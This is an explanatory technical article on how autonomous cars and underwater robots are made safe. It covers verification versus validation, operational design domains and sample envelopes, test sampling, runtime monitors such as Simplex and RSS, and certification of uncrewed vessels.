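# Operating Envelopes, Staged Field Trials and Certification of Autonomous Vehicles and Undersea Robots

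## Why reading the software is not enough

An autonomous vehicle senses its surroundings, decides what to do and moves without a person at the controls. The term covers self-driving cars on public roads and undersea robots that work without a cable or pilot. Most of the decisions in both come from software, and engineers find real faults by examining it. But the machine's safety also depends on fog, traffic, currents, worn parts and the people nearby, none of which are in the code. Engineers and regulators therefore restrict the conditions in which the machine may work, widen those conditions in stages as evidence comes in, approve the machine based on that evidence, and keep collecting reports afterwards.

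### Two machines without a pilot

On the road, the machine is a car with an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task. ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022) divides that task into steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. The standard also uses the industry's scale of automation, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and step in when needed. At Level 3, the lowest level with an ADS, the driver may do something else but must be ready to take over. At Level 4, nobody has to take over. If ice blocks a sensor, the system itself must bring the car to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable state such as being stopped at the roadside.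 A Level 4 system works only within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions its makers specified, such as one city in dry weather.

An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) is an untethered robot that carries out a mission such as surveying a pipeline. In *Mission Assurance for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, Siil (2021) describes it as sensors, actuators such as propellers and rudders, and an "autonomy engine" of processors and software that connects them. Radio carries only a short way through seawater, so a person on the ship can seldom correct a mistake while it is happening. Siil uses the example of a fictional company that wants to replace its piloted tourist submersibles with AUVs. The vehicles could run aground, hit a pier, collide with a ship or another submersible, or stray into deep water, where a disabled vehicle may sink past its maximum operating depth. An AUV whose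 computer fails may have no safe place to stop, whereas a car can usually brake to a halt.

### Three questions about one machine

People who ask whether such a machine is safe tend to conflate three questions: whether the code meets its specification, whether the specification is right for the world the machine will operate in, and whether the finished machine behaves safely there.

In verification, engineers check whether code meets its stated requirements. Validation also considers the outside world, and ISO describes it as assurance, based on examination and tests, that the acceptance criteria "will be achieved with a sufficient level of confidence". An acceptance criterion sets the level of risk that people will tolerate, such as one accident per so many kilometres. A validation target makes that level testable, for example by requiring an endurance run of so many hours without hazardous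 behaviour. Risk here means the probability of harm combined with its severity, and it is unreasonable when society judges it unacceptable in the context. The acceptable level of risk is therefore partly a moral judgement, and engineers cannot determine it by reading the code.

A car can be unsafe even when its software meets the specification. ISO gives the example of an adaptive cruise control with an incomplete specification of the following distance. The car follows too closely, even if the programmers implemented the specification exactly. If engineers then correct the distance, the car may still hit the vehicle in front on a wet road, because its worn tyres no longer have the grip that the new distance requires.

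### What inspection and proof establish

Code review, in which programmers read one another's work, catches mistakes that tests rarely reach, such as a mishandled error or a wrong unit. It can also turn up malicious code, a threat that Siil takes seriously enough to place no trust in the autonomy engine. Component tests run one part of the software on its own, and engineers measure how much of that part the tests have exercised. One measure is branch coverage, which ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), known as ISO 26262, defines as the percentage of branches in a program's control flow that run during a test. An if-statement has two branches, one for true and one for false, so a test that only makes the condition true covers half of it. Full coverage shows that every branch ran at least once, but a branch that gave the right answer on that run may still give a wrong one for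 another input.

Formal proof closes this gap. The engineer describes the requirement and the program mathematically and shows, usually with a computer's help, that no input can break the requirement, including inputs that nobody thought to test. The result is guaranteed only if the program matches its description and the hardware works as assumed. For a small component with a clear job, a proof is about the strongest evidence an engineer can get. Siil proposes a separate "resilience module" that monitors the autonomy engine and overrides it when safety is at risk. He expects its builders to use formal verification and source-code analysis, and suspects that, with present techniques, the module will be less capable than the engine it supervises.

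### A proven rule and a missed pedestrian

Suppose engineers prove the following rule for a car's braking software:

For every object *o*: if label(*o*) = "pedestrian" and distance(*o*) < *d*, then brake.

Suppose engineers prove that a car's software always brakes for an object labelled "person" that is nearer than a distance *d*. The car then meets a person in fog, and the detector, the component that finds objects in the camera image, reports nothing. No object carries the label, so the car drives on without breaking the rule. To conclude that the car brakes for every actual person nearer than *d*, the engineers also need the premise that the detector labels every such person. That premise is about cameras, fog and human bodies, so only observation can support it.

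Real designs have this shape. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, study an automated valet parking system, which takes over a car at a drop-off point and parks it. An emergency brake acts whenever the object detector identifies an obstacle within a critical distance. The safety requirement is that the car shall not collide with pedestrians unless it is stationary. Their analysis ties detection to rain, fog, snow, lighting, the angle of the sun and the car's own speed. The chance that such a car misses a person it meets is a sum over conditions:

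P(miss) = Σ P(*c*) × P(miss | *c*)

Here P(*c*) is the share of encounters that happen in condition *c*, and P(miss | *c*) is the detector's miss rate in that condition. A proof about the braking rule does not change any term in this sum.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 2% of encounters with people happen in dense fog, where the detector misses one person in ten, and that it misses one in ten thousand otherwise. Fog then contributes 0.002 to the overall miss rate and all other conditions about 0.0001, so about 95% of the misses happen in fog. If the operator keeps the car off the road in fog, the miss rate per encounter falls about twentyfold without any change to the software. This calculation assumes that someone knows the miss rate in fog and that fog is on the list of conditions.

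### Where inspection runs out

Reviewers learn less from the code about perception than about any other part of the machine. A modern detector is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers adjusted by training on labelled images. Nobody wrote down a rule for what a person looks like, so a reviewer has no text to check the code against. Siil calls such components a black box, in which even the developers may not know the reasoning behind every decision. Branch coverage is also much less informative, because a network typically does much the same arithmetic on every image, so a single photograph may exercise nearly all of its code.

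Researchers can prove for some networks that a slight change in pixel values will not change the label on a given image. But they must first state the property mathematically, and nobody has such a statement for "there is a person in this picture".

The standards bodies know of the difficulty. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) draws on an earlier survey by Salay and Czarnecki of the gaps that appear when engineers apply ISO 26262's process requirements to learned components. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) focuses on machine learning, and its listed subjects include the quality and completeness of data and the evidence for an overall safety argument. Much of the evidence therefore shifts from the program's code to the data used to train it.

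The surroundings are no easier to write down. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance divide vehicle lighting into two bands, ambient light into five, rain into three, fog into five, snow into three and the car's speed into three. That makes 1,350 combinations for a car that only has to park, without counting the sun's angle, the road surface or pedestrians' movements. Many of these combinations will never occur, but somebody still has to identify them.

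Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) argue in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that any such description is an approximation. The range of a single parameter can be evident, they write, but when weather is involved, the interactions between parameters are "almost impossible to define beforehand". They therefore derive the description from recorded data. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance do something similar with simulation runs. They first divided speed into bands at 31 and 60 km/h, but a decision tree fitted to the runs put a limit near 44 km/h for one combination of light, visibility and sun angle. Another of their published rules, however, allows speeds above 57 km/h in those same conditions as long as the rain stays below a certain rate, so an engineer still has to check what the data produce. The data also cannot include conditions that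 no one has yet met or simulated. ISO 21448 has separate clauses for evaluating known and unknown scenarios.

Other failures cannot be traced to a single part. Engineers often guard against a broken sensor by fitting two and comparing their readings. ISO describes a pair of temperature sensors that put the system into a safe state when their readings differ by 5 °C or more. If one cause makes both sensors drift the same way, the difference stays small, and the comparison software raises no alarm even though every line of it is correct.

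Human behavior adds to the combinations of conditions that can cause harm. In an example from ISO 21448, a Level 2 highway assistant steers wrongly under one condition, and the camera that should detect an inattentive driver fails under another. Harm can occur only when both conditions are present and the driver has stopped watching. Similarly, in the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, a test car's software and its safety driver (the person who should take over when needed) both failed to respond in time. A review of the steering code would not cover the driver's behavior. At sea, the outcome can also depend on location, since a power failure that strands an AUV in shallow water may destroy it in deep water.

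### When nothing is broken

The car in the fog has no burnt-out chip or programming error, so ISO treats its failure separately. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. These malfunctions include random hardware failures and systematic failures, which come from mistakes in design or manufacture. Engineers assign each safety requirement an integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the most stringent measures. ISO wrote the series on the assumption that the intended function is safe, and the part on supporting processes excludes the systems' "nominal performance".

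ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns harm that occurs even though everything works as built. The cause can be an insufficiency of specification, such as a specification that omits an uncommon road sign, or a performance insufficiency, such as a sensor's short range. Neither causes harm until a triggering condition activates it. In ISO's example, an emergency-braking system mistakes a road sign on a highway for a car ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the poor classification, and the trigger is whatever circumstance made the sign look like a car. When a detector misses a pedestrian in fog, the insufficiency is the detector's limited perception and the trigger is the fog.

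| What goes wrong | Main standard | Would reading the code find it? |
|---|---|---|
| A chip fails and a braking command never arrives | ISO 26262 | No, though a review can check the software's response |
| A programmer reverses a comparison | ISO 26262 | Probably |
| The specification omits an uncommon road sign | ISO 21448 | Not by comparison with that specification |
| The detector misses a person in fog | ISO 21448 | No |
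| A driver falls asleep while supervising a Level 2 system | ISO 21448 | No |
| An attacker exploits a security flaw | ISO/SAE 21434 | Sometimes |

ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be read as systematic faults, but covers them in a separate standard because they need different measures. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that engineers must then work to keep the two frameworks consistent, and that ISO 26262 gives them no clear way to validate a safety concept when the sensors are noisy. ISO has the stronger argument in the fog case, because the remedy is another sensor, more training data or a ban on driving in fog, and a debugger would be of little use. The paper's other criticism is harder to answer. For Level 3 and above, ISO 21448 suggests breaking down an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into performance figures for its components,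 but is vague about how to do this. A manufacturer may therefore know how many accidents per million kilometres society would accept without knowing how many pedestrians the detector may miss.

### How the other evidence fits together

Because inspection leaves these gaps, engineers first set an operating envelope, which defines the place, weather, traffic, depth or ice cover in which the machine may work. The ODD is the road-vehicle version. The machine must also stay within a safety envelope, a set of limits on its own state such as speed, distance to others or height above the seabed. A run-time monitor triggers a fallback if the machine goes outside its limits. Trials build up exposure, meaning the miles, hours or missions over which engineers count failures. At each release gate, engineers must show stated evidence before operation moves to a riskier stage. The developer sets out the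 results in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Certification is the formal decision, by an authority or an independent body, that the system meets the stated requirements. After approval, in-service monitoring collects safety events, which can lead engineers to narrow the envelope or revise the argument. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026. These rules follow much the same plan. According to a session report that GlobalAutoRegs reproduces, the co-chair of the drafting group told delegates in March that the drafts relied more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

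## Describing the conditions a machine may operate in

Engineers write an operating envelope as a list of conditions with a limit for each. They use it to decide what to test, and regulators use it to state what they have approved. For road vehicles, the international reference is ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), which lists the attributes of an operational design domain (ODD) and gives rules for writing them down. It draws on PAS 1883, a British Standards Institution (BSI) specification titled *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020). BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025), a guide to applying the ISO standard, has since replaced PAS 1883, but the 2020 version is a convenient source of figures for rain, wind, snow and light.

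ISO distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, which is the set of conditions in the place where the vehicle will work. For example, a company might want to serve a city with snowy winters using a car designed for rain but not snow. ISO expects some gap between the two domains in every practical case, because no ODD covers everything that happens on real streets. The developer therefore has to define the ODD's boundary objectively and give the car a fallback manoeuvre for conditions outside it.

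### What goes into an ODD

ISO sorts the attributes into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery is everything with a fixed location, such as road types, lanes, signs, junctions, tunnels and the road surface. A movable bridge counts as scenery even though it opens for ships. Dynamic elements are the other road users, including animals and parked cars, and the automated vehicle itself, whose speed is also an attribute. There can also be limits on traffic density and flow rate.

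Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, light and connectivity. BSI suggests calling rain light below 2.5 millimetres per hour, moderate up to 7.6, heavy up to 50, violent up to 100 and a cloudburst above that. A description of wind needs an average speed and a gust speed. Daylight means more than 2,000 lux and night less than 1 lux. Connectivity, meaning satellite positioning and radio links to other vehicles or roadside equipment, matters only if the system needs it to drive safely.

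The level of detail in an ODD changes what the developer has promised. Under BSI's rules, an ODD that permits "rain" also covers cloudbursts, so a developer whose car can handle only light rain must state the 2.5 mm/h limit. Attributes can also depend on one another. ISO gives the example of a car that may drive at 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. BSI warns that a checklist may not capture such a rule and says that sentences express it better.

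### A sample envelope for a city robotaxi

A short ODD for a fictional robotaxi might look like the table below. The rain limit is the top of BSI's moderate band, the two speeds come from ISO's example, and the other limits are invented.

| Attribute | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Mapped streets within the city boundary | Everywhere else |
| Roads | Paved streets with limits up to 70 km/h | Motorways, unpaved roads, railway crossings |
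| Road surface | Dry or wet | Ice, snow, flooding |
| Rain | Up to 7.6 mm/h, averaged over one minute | Heavier rain |
| Fog | Visibility of at least 50 m | Thicker fog |
| Light | Day, or night with street lighting | Unlit streets at night |
| Other traffic | Cars, buses, cyclists, pedestrians, animals | Streets closed for events |
| Own speed | Up to 70 km/h, or 40 km/h while rain is falling | Higher speeds |
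| Connectivity | Satellite positioning and a mobile data link | Loss of either for more than 10 seconds |

Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, point out that existing standards are typically written in natural language, which test software cannot easily use. They write an ISO 34503 operational design domain (ODD) in Pkl, a configuration language from Apple. Their template limits lane width to between 2.7 and 3.2 metres and has no default for which side of the road traffic drives on, so the ODD's author must choose one. Such checks would help with errors like one in BSI's sample, which allows curves with a "radius of curvature" below 1/500 m. Read literally, that means a radius under two millimetres, though BSI presumably meant bends no tighter than a 500-metre radius. However, software that checks ranges cannot determine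 whether 50 metres of visibility is enough.

Real envelopes can be much wider than the sample. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) once authorised Waymo to run commercial services with light-duty autonomous vehicles in parts of two counties, on roads with limits up to 65 mph, in rain and light fog. According to a Waymo filing, the DMV approved a larger area, including San Diego and Sacramento, in November 2025. In an August statement, Waymo (2026) describes an intended ODD that covers all roadway types, all speed limits, all rain and all fog, but excludes driverless operation in widespread snow or ice accumulation. An ODD this wide removes few hazards, so the safety evidence has to cover the worst fog and rain as well. The California DMV (2025) proposed a rule that would also require a manufacturer to certify that its vehicles cannot drive themselves outside the ODD it has disclosed.

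### An envelope for an undersea robot

An AUV needs limits on a different set of conditions. Suppose an operator surveys a pipeline with a vehicle that cruises at 1.5 metres per second and can withstand the pressure at 500 metres. Its envelope, again with invented figures, might be:

| Attribute | Limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Water depth | 30 to 400 m | A disabled vehicle reaches the seabed before its pressure limit |
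| Current | Up to 0.5 m/s | The vehicle can still travel against it |
| Seabed | Charted sand or mud, gentle slopes | There are fewer ledges and wrecks to hit |
| Ice cover | None | The vehicle can surface anywhere |
| Communications | Acoustic link within 3 km of the ship, satellite contact at the surface every four hours | The crew learns of a problem within hours |
| Distance from recovery | Up to 10 km from the ship, waves below 2 m | The crew can reach the vehicle and lift it aboard |

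These limits depend on one another too. In still water, the AUV needs about 1.9 hours to cover the 10 kilometres back to the ship. Against a current of 0.5 m/s, it moves over the seabed at only 1 m/s and needs 2.8 hours. Against a current of 1.2 m/s, it would need more than nine hours, and its battery might not last. An operator who expects stronger currents therefore has to shorten the permitted distance or plan the route so that the vehicle returns with the current. Under ice, the vehicle cannot surface, so an otherwise minor fault can lead to its loss.

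### Approval for named tasks

At sea, certifiers may also include the task in the operating envelope. According to Baker and Balfour's *Certifying for Operate Safely*, certifiers will approve an uncrewed naval surface boat only for specific tasks at set speeds and ranges. A crewed Type 23 frigate, by contrast, can perform military operations and carry more than 120 people at over 20 knots in conditions up to the most severe sea state.

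The main example is APAC24, a standard Royal Navy boat with an added autonomy package. In October 2023 the Naval Authority Technical Group certified it to operate with nobody on board, but only for experiments with autonomous systems and within a predefined area. The area matters because a boat's design cannot remove all the risk to other people at sea. The operator can reduce the remaining risk by keeping the boat away from them, for example with a geofence (an electronic boundary).

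Baker and Balfour ask whether certifiers demand more of uncrewed boats than of crewed ones out of distrust. The difference is partly reasonable. A crew can respond to conditions that nobody listed, and the rules for crewed ships are based on long experience, which they acknowledge is missing for uncrewed boats. Their more serious complaint is that the regulators who watched an APAC24 demonstration had no specific criteria for it to meet, so an operator in that position cannot know what evidence would get a wider envelope approved.

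### From an envelope to test cases

Test engineers divide the envelope into cells, each with one value or band for every attribute. The number of cells grows quickly. Ten attributes with four values each give

4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 cells.

If each cell takes one minute to simulate, a single computer would need about two years to run every cell once. Adding an eleventh attribute with four values would extend that to about eight years.

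One remedy is to begin with a very small part of the envelope. Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, call such a part a micro-ODD and demonstrate the method on a simulated shunting locomotive in a Munich rail yard. The locomotive makes one movement, from track 155 to track 112, in clear weather between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. The researchers divide the route into four sections, starting a new one wherever the track layout adds a feature such as another set of points. They represent obstacles as cubes with edges of up to three metres, so they don't have to list every possible obstacle. They ran eight variations of the four resulting scenarios, each with six cube sizes and once with no cube, for a total of 56 test runs.

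Even this small set exposed serious faults. The software reliably detected half-metre cubes but lost cubes of about two metres, so it missed an obstacle roughly the size of a freight wagon. It also stopped for objects on a neighbouring track, because its map described the 1.5-kilometre route with only 27 points and put the curves in the wrong place. When the track was clear, the locomotive drove past its destination because nobody had programmed it to stop there. The method is good at finding faults early. Even if the software had passed, the tests would have covered only one movement in fine weather, and the engineers would still have needed to add rain, darkness and other tracks one at a time.

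A situation-coverage grid covers the whole envelope but describes it coarsely. *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (Proma, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) applies one to a warehouse robot, using four yes-or-no factors: whether the robot is passing through a door, and whether an obstacle, a person or another robot is present. The paper then adds the probability of moving between the resulting 2⁴ = 16 situations. With nothing nearby, the example robot has an 85% chance of staying in that situation at the next step, a 5% chance of meeting another robot, a 3% chance of meeting a person, a 6% chance of going through a door and a 1% chance of failing. Once another robot is present, the chance of failure rises to 7.6%.

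A program called a model checker uses these figures to calculate the probability of reaching a failure from any starting situation. The calculation needs a time limit, because if failure is possible from every situation and the model has no safe end point, the probability that the robot eventually fails is 1. Proma and colleagues leave out situations that did not come up in testing, and they acknowledge that this can omit rare but dangerous ones.

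### Weighting conditions by how often they occur

Engineers need fewer tests for a large grid if they cover every pair of values instead of every cell. The grid of ten attributes contains 720 such pairs, and each test covers 45, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can include them all. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, objects that the results of such tests do not give the failure rate in service. His example is a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester would measure 94% accuracy with 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures, but 86% with the opposite mix. With Germany's ratio of roughly four cats to three dogs, the accuracy would be 90.7%.

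Wiesbrock therefore attaches a probability to each cell. Writing a million probabilities by hand is impractical, so the modeller states how common each value is and how attributes influence one another, for instance that it is warmer in summer than in winter. Software then computes a consistent probability for every combination. Engineers can draw test cases at random from this model, or reweight old test results to match it. They should keep subdividing cells until the system is about equally likely to fail anywhere within a cell, although Wiesbrock admits that this can hardly be done systematically.

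The model also gives a rule for when to stop testing. If *p̂* is the measured failure rate and *d* is the acceptable error in it, the number of random tests must be at least

*n* ≥ (*z*/*d*)² × *p̂*

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Suppose the system may fail in one case in 1,000 and engineers expect half that rate. With *p̂* = 0.0005 and *d* = 0.0004, they need about 12,000 tests. For a limit of one in a million, with *p̂* and *d* scaled down to match, they need about 12 million. Wiesbrock recommends simulation for this reason.

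A random sample of 12,000 tests would probably not include a condition that occurs once in 100,000 encounters, however dangerous that condition is. An average can also hide a group for which the system works badly. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a train is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion but one dark-skinned person in 50 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about equal to the limit. He concludes that the limit must hold for each group separately. Engineers can also check the limit separately in fog or darkness. They need random samples to estimate the overall failure rate and deliberate tests of rare conditions to find out what happens in them.

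### Where a written envelope falls short

The wording of an ODD determines whether it includes conditions that nobody thought of. Skoglund and colleagues distinguish a restrictive ODD, which includes only what it lists, from a permissive one, which includes everything it does not exclude. A restrictive ODD is safer in principle, but a car that cannot recognise an unlisted hazard will still drive on. Listing conditions by category can also mislead. BSI puts flooding under road surface and rain under weather, so a developer can permit all rain without having considered flooded roads, the subject of a Waymo recall in 2026. The cubes in the Munich tests partly address the problem of unlisted hazards, since the software only has to notice that something is on the track. But a simulated cube reveals little about an obstacle that reflects laser light poorly.

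Conditions that are each acceptable can also be dangerous in combination. The sample robotaxi may drive at 70 km/h, on a wet road, and in fog with 50 metres of visibility. If it reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² on a dry road and 4 m/s² on a wet one, it needs about 37 metres to stop from 70 km/h on the dry road and 57 metres on the wet one. The longer distance is safe in clear air but exceeds what the robotaxi can see in fog. The 40 km/h limit does not prevent this, because it applies only while rain is falling, and the road stays wet afterwards. Tests of every pair of values could miss the danger, which arises only when speed, fog and wet road coincide. The developer could correct it by tying the speed limit to the wet surface and the visibility.

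Other limits are clearly defined but hard to measure from the vehicle. BSI notes that rainfall can change within seconds and over tens of metres, so a car may meet much heavier rain than the average at the nearest gauge. Visibility describes what the human eye can see, and BSI cautions that it applies directly only to sensors that use visible light. An AUV can likewise have trouble measuring a current it has not yet reached. ISO requires developers to define attributes so that the system can tell whether it is still inside the ODD, and to test the system inside, outside and across the boundary. The standard excludes requirements for monitoring those attributes, and detecting an exit is a separate engineering problem.

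A developer can avoid many of these difficulties by drawing the envelope narrowly, but the approval then applies to little of everyday use. The Munich tests cover four hours of the day. If the sky were clear at that time on 40% of days, the tests would represent less than 7% of the year. A useful approval therefore needs a second figure, the share of the target operational domain that the envelope covers. A robotaxi that is safe in its ODD but has to stop whenever it rains may be of little use to a city, and frequent stops in traffic also create risks.

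### Envelopes derived from operating data

To derive an ODD from recorded data, Christensen and colleagues treat each recorded state, such as a combination of altitude and speed, as an anchor point. Around each anchor they place a bell-shaped function *αᵢ*(*x*), which equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. They combine these functions into a single score for any condition *x*:

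*α*(*x*) = 1 − Π (1 − *αᵢ*(*x*))

If two nearby anchors contribute 0.6 and 0.5, for example, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A condition belongs to the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. The threshold is set using held-out records, so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of similar conditions.

A method for estimating a system's operating limits from recorded data was tested on an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose real limits were already known. More than 99% of the test points that the method accepted were inside those limits. But at a threshold meant to exclude at most 10% of valid records, it accepted only 59% of the valid test points for the vertical part of the system and 46% for the horizontal part. The records did not cover large parts of the permitted range.

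The method did much better than the convex hull, an outline around all the data. When the authors removed one region from the vertical system's domain, the convex hull still accepted 55% of test points there, while their method accepted 4%. The method's rate fell to about 0.6% after they supplied examples of forbidden states from the region, but this required knowing which states to forbid.

Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the main limit of their method is that the derived ODD shows where operating data are dense, not necessarily where operation is safe. It will include fog if a fleet has often driven in fog and nobody has marked those records as unacceptable, and it will exclude a safe condition that the fleet has never encountered. The authors offer the method as one piece of evidence for a safety case, alongside expert judgement. They have not tested how well it works when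 records are mislabelled or when conditions change between development and service.

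## Keeping the machine within safe limits while it runs

A written envelope protects people only if a run-time monitor on the machine checks current conditions against it. Engineers can often express limits on the machine's own state, such as its distance from the car ahead, as a formula. Limits on the surroundings are harder to monitor because the machine has to detect conditions such as a flooded street or thickening fog.

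### A complex controller with a simple backup

Lui Sha described the usual design, called Simplex, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). The machine has two controllers. One is complex and performs well, but engineers cannot prove that it is safe, often because it contains a neural network. The backup performs worse but is simple enough to analyse fully. Control then runs in short cycles, of perhaps a tenth of a second each:

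1. The complex controller proposes an action, such as speeding up.
2. The monitor predicts where that action would leave the machine, allowing for sensor errors and disturbances such as a gust or a current.
3. If the backup could still keep the machine within its safety envelope from there, a switch passes the action to the motors and brakes.
4. If it could not, the switch gives control to the backup, which brakes, levels off or surfaces.

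The check in step 3 is stricter than asking whether the machine is inside its limits now. Let *S* be the set of states within the safety envelope, and let *R* be the smaller set of states from which the backup can keep the machine in *S*. The monitor allows action *u* in state *x* only if

*f*(*x*, *u*, *w*) is in *R* for every disturbance *w* in the assumed range,

where *f* is the model that predicts the next state. Suppose an AUV with a depth limit of 400 metres can sink another 10 metres before it levels off from a dive. The monitor has to act by 390 metres. At 395 metres the vehicle is still within its limit, but the backup can no longer keep it there.

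If the machine starts in *R*, and the model and the backup work as assumed, it never leaves *S*, whatever the complex controller proposes. Engineers can therefore focus their proofs on a few small components. ASTM International, a standards body, described this arrangement for aircraft in F3269, first published in 2017. The standard calls for a safety monitor, a switch, one or more recovery functions, and an input manager that checks the data the monitor relies on. Siil's resilience module for AUVs has much the same purpose.

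The input manager matters because a monitor can share the weaknesses of the controller it supervises. If both use the same camera and detector, both miss the same pedestrian. A separate radar helps, though heavy rain may degrade both the camera and the radar.

Monitors also raise false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks. It makes 36,000 checks an hour, so it stops the machine unnecessarily about once every 28 hours. Engineers could require three failed checks in a row before the machine stops, which would prevent most false alarms caused by isolated errors. But this delays the response by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 20 m/s travels another 4 metres, and it does little to prevent false alarms caused by errors that last several seconds.

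### A following distance for cars

For cars, the best-known formal safety envelope is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS has rules for sideways distance, right of way and blocked views, but its simplest rule gives the distance a car must keep behind another. The rule uses these quantities:

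- *v*ᵣ is the speed of the rear car and *v*_f the speed of the front car.
- *ρ* is the response time, from the moment the front car brakes until the rear car does.
- *a* is the highest acceleration of the rear car during the response time.
- *b*_min is the braking that the rear car will at least achieve.
- *b*_max is the hardest braking that the front car might achieve.

In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still speeding up. During the response time, the rear car covers *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² and reaches a speed of *v*ᵣ + *aρ*. A car braking steadily from speed *v* at rate *b* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*b*) to stop, so the rear car then travels another (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)²/(2*b*_min). The front car travels *v*_f²/(2*b*_max). The rear car must start far enough back to make up the difference:

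*d*_min = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)²/(2*b*_min) − *v*_f²/(2*b*_max)

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. Comparing the stopping points is enough as long as the front car brakes at least as hard as the rear car. In that case, once the rear car is faster, it stays faster until the front car has stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when both cars are at rest.

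The table compares two cases, one where the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² on a dry road and one where it brakes at 3 m/s² on a wet road. In both, the two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 2 m/s² and the front car brakes at 8 m/s².

| Part of the calculation | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car, response time | 10.25 m | 10.25 m |
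| Rear car, braking from 21 m/s | 55.1 m | 73.5 m |
| Front car, braking from 20 m/s | −25 m | −25 m |
| Minimum distance | about 40 m | about 59 m |

Now suppose the road is wet but the monitor still assumes the dry-road braking rate of 4 m/s². The rear car keeps a gap of 40 metres and the monitor raises no alarm. If the front car brakes to a halt, the rear car has about 55 metres left when it starts to brake. Braking at 3 m/s², it hits the front car at 10.5 m/s, or 38 km/h. The proof is still correct, because it only covers cars that can brake at 4 m/s².

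Engineers therefore have to measure these values in the field, with worn tyres, a full load and different road surfaces. They can test their own brakes, but *b*_max describes how hard other people's cars brake. A front car that hits a parked lorry also stops far more abruptly than any brakes allow. If the front car in the dry example stopped without its 25 metres of braking, the rear car would need a gap of about 65 metres. Larger gaps are hard to maintain because other drivers move into them and the car has to drop back again. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard on such safety models, lists assumptions about other road users that a developer should consider, but the developer chooses the numbers.

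### Collision rules as an envelope at sea

Ships follow international collision regulations known as COLREGS. Costello and Xu, in *Generating certification evidence for the certification of collision avoidance*, use these regulations to define a "clearance envelope" for an uncrewed US Navy surface vessel, meaning the conditions in which officials would certify the vessel to make its own decisions. The vessel may steer any course until an encounter requires action under the regulations.

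The software first applies a rule of thumb from cautious naval captains, which treats another ship as no threat if its closest point of approach is more than 3 nautical miles off the bow, 2 off the side or 1 off the stern. If the ship will come closer, the software works through the regulations in order. It checks whether one vessel is overtaking the other, then whether one has priority by type, as a sailing vessel does over a powered one, and then whether the two are meeting head-on or crossing. These checks determine which vessel must give way and which must hold its course. A vessel that is holding its course may turn if the other has not done enough to give way by the time they are 5 nautical miles apart, and must turn if the other enters a critical area around it.

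Costello and Xu write this as a state machine, a diagram of situations and the events that lead from one to another. This form makes gaps in the rules easier to find, including in their own version. In their table of events, the vessel leaves the state of holding its course only if the other ship manoeuvres, but the accompanying text also lets it act when the other ship does nothing. A vessel programmed from the table alone would hold its course towards a ship that never turns. The table also has no route back to avoiding action if a ship that was going to pass safely then turns towards the vessel.

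The supporting evidence is modest. Costello and Xu applied the protocol by hand to ten questions from the navy's training for watch officers, and it gave the right answer each time. They also applied it to the destroyer USS *Fitzgerald*, which failed to give way to a container ship off Japan in June 2017, leading to a collision that killed seven sailors. The bridge crew had detected the other ship at 12 nautical miles, and the ships were closing at just over 30 knots, so the crew had more than 20 minutes to turn. Costello and Xu conclude that the protocol would have prevented the collision. But the protocol covers only two ships in clear sight of each other, and other merchant ships were near the *Fitzgerald* that night. It also assumes that the sensors give an accurate picture. The researchers say that their analysis falls short of a formal verification and that simulation and vessel trials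 are still needed.

Costello (2020), in *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, analysed flight tests of a related system, a helicopter that chose a landing spot and landed by itself. It could do this under controlled conditions, but not in unanticipated conditions where a pilot would have used judgement. An unfinished landing is still better than a crash, and a helicopter that refuses a doubtful site may be doing what its monitor should make it do.

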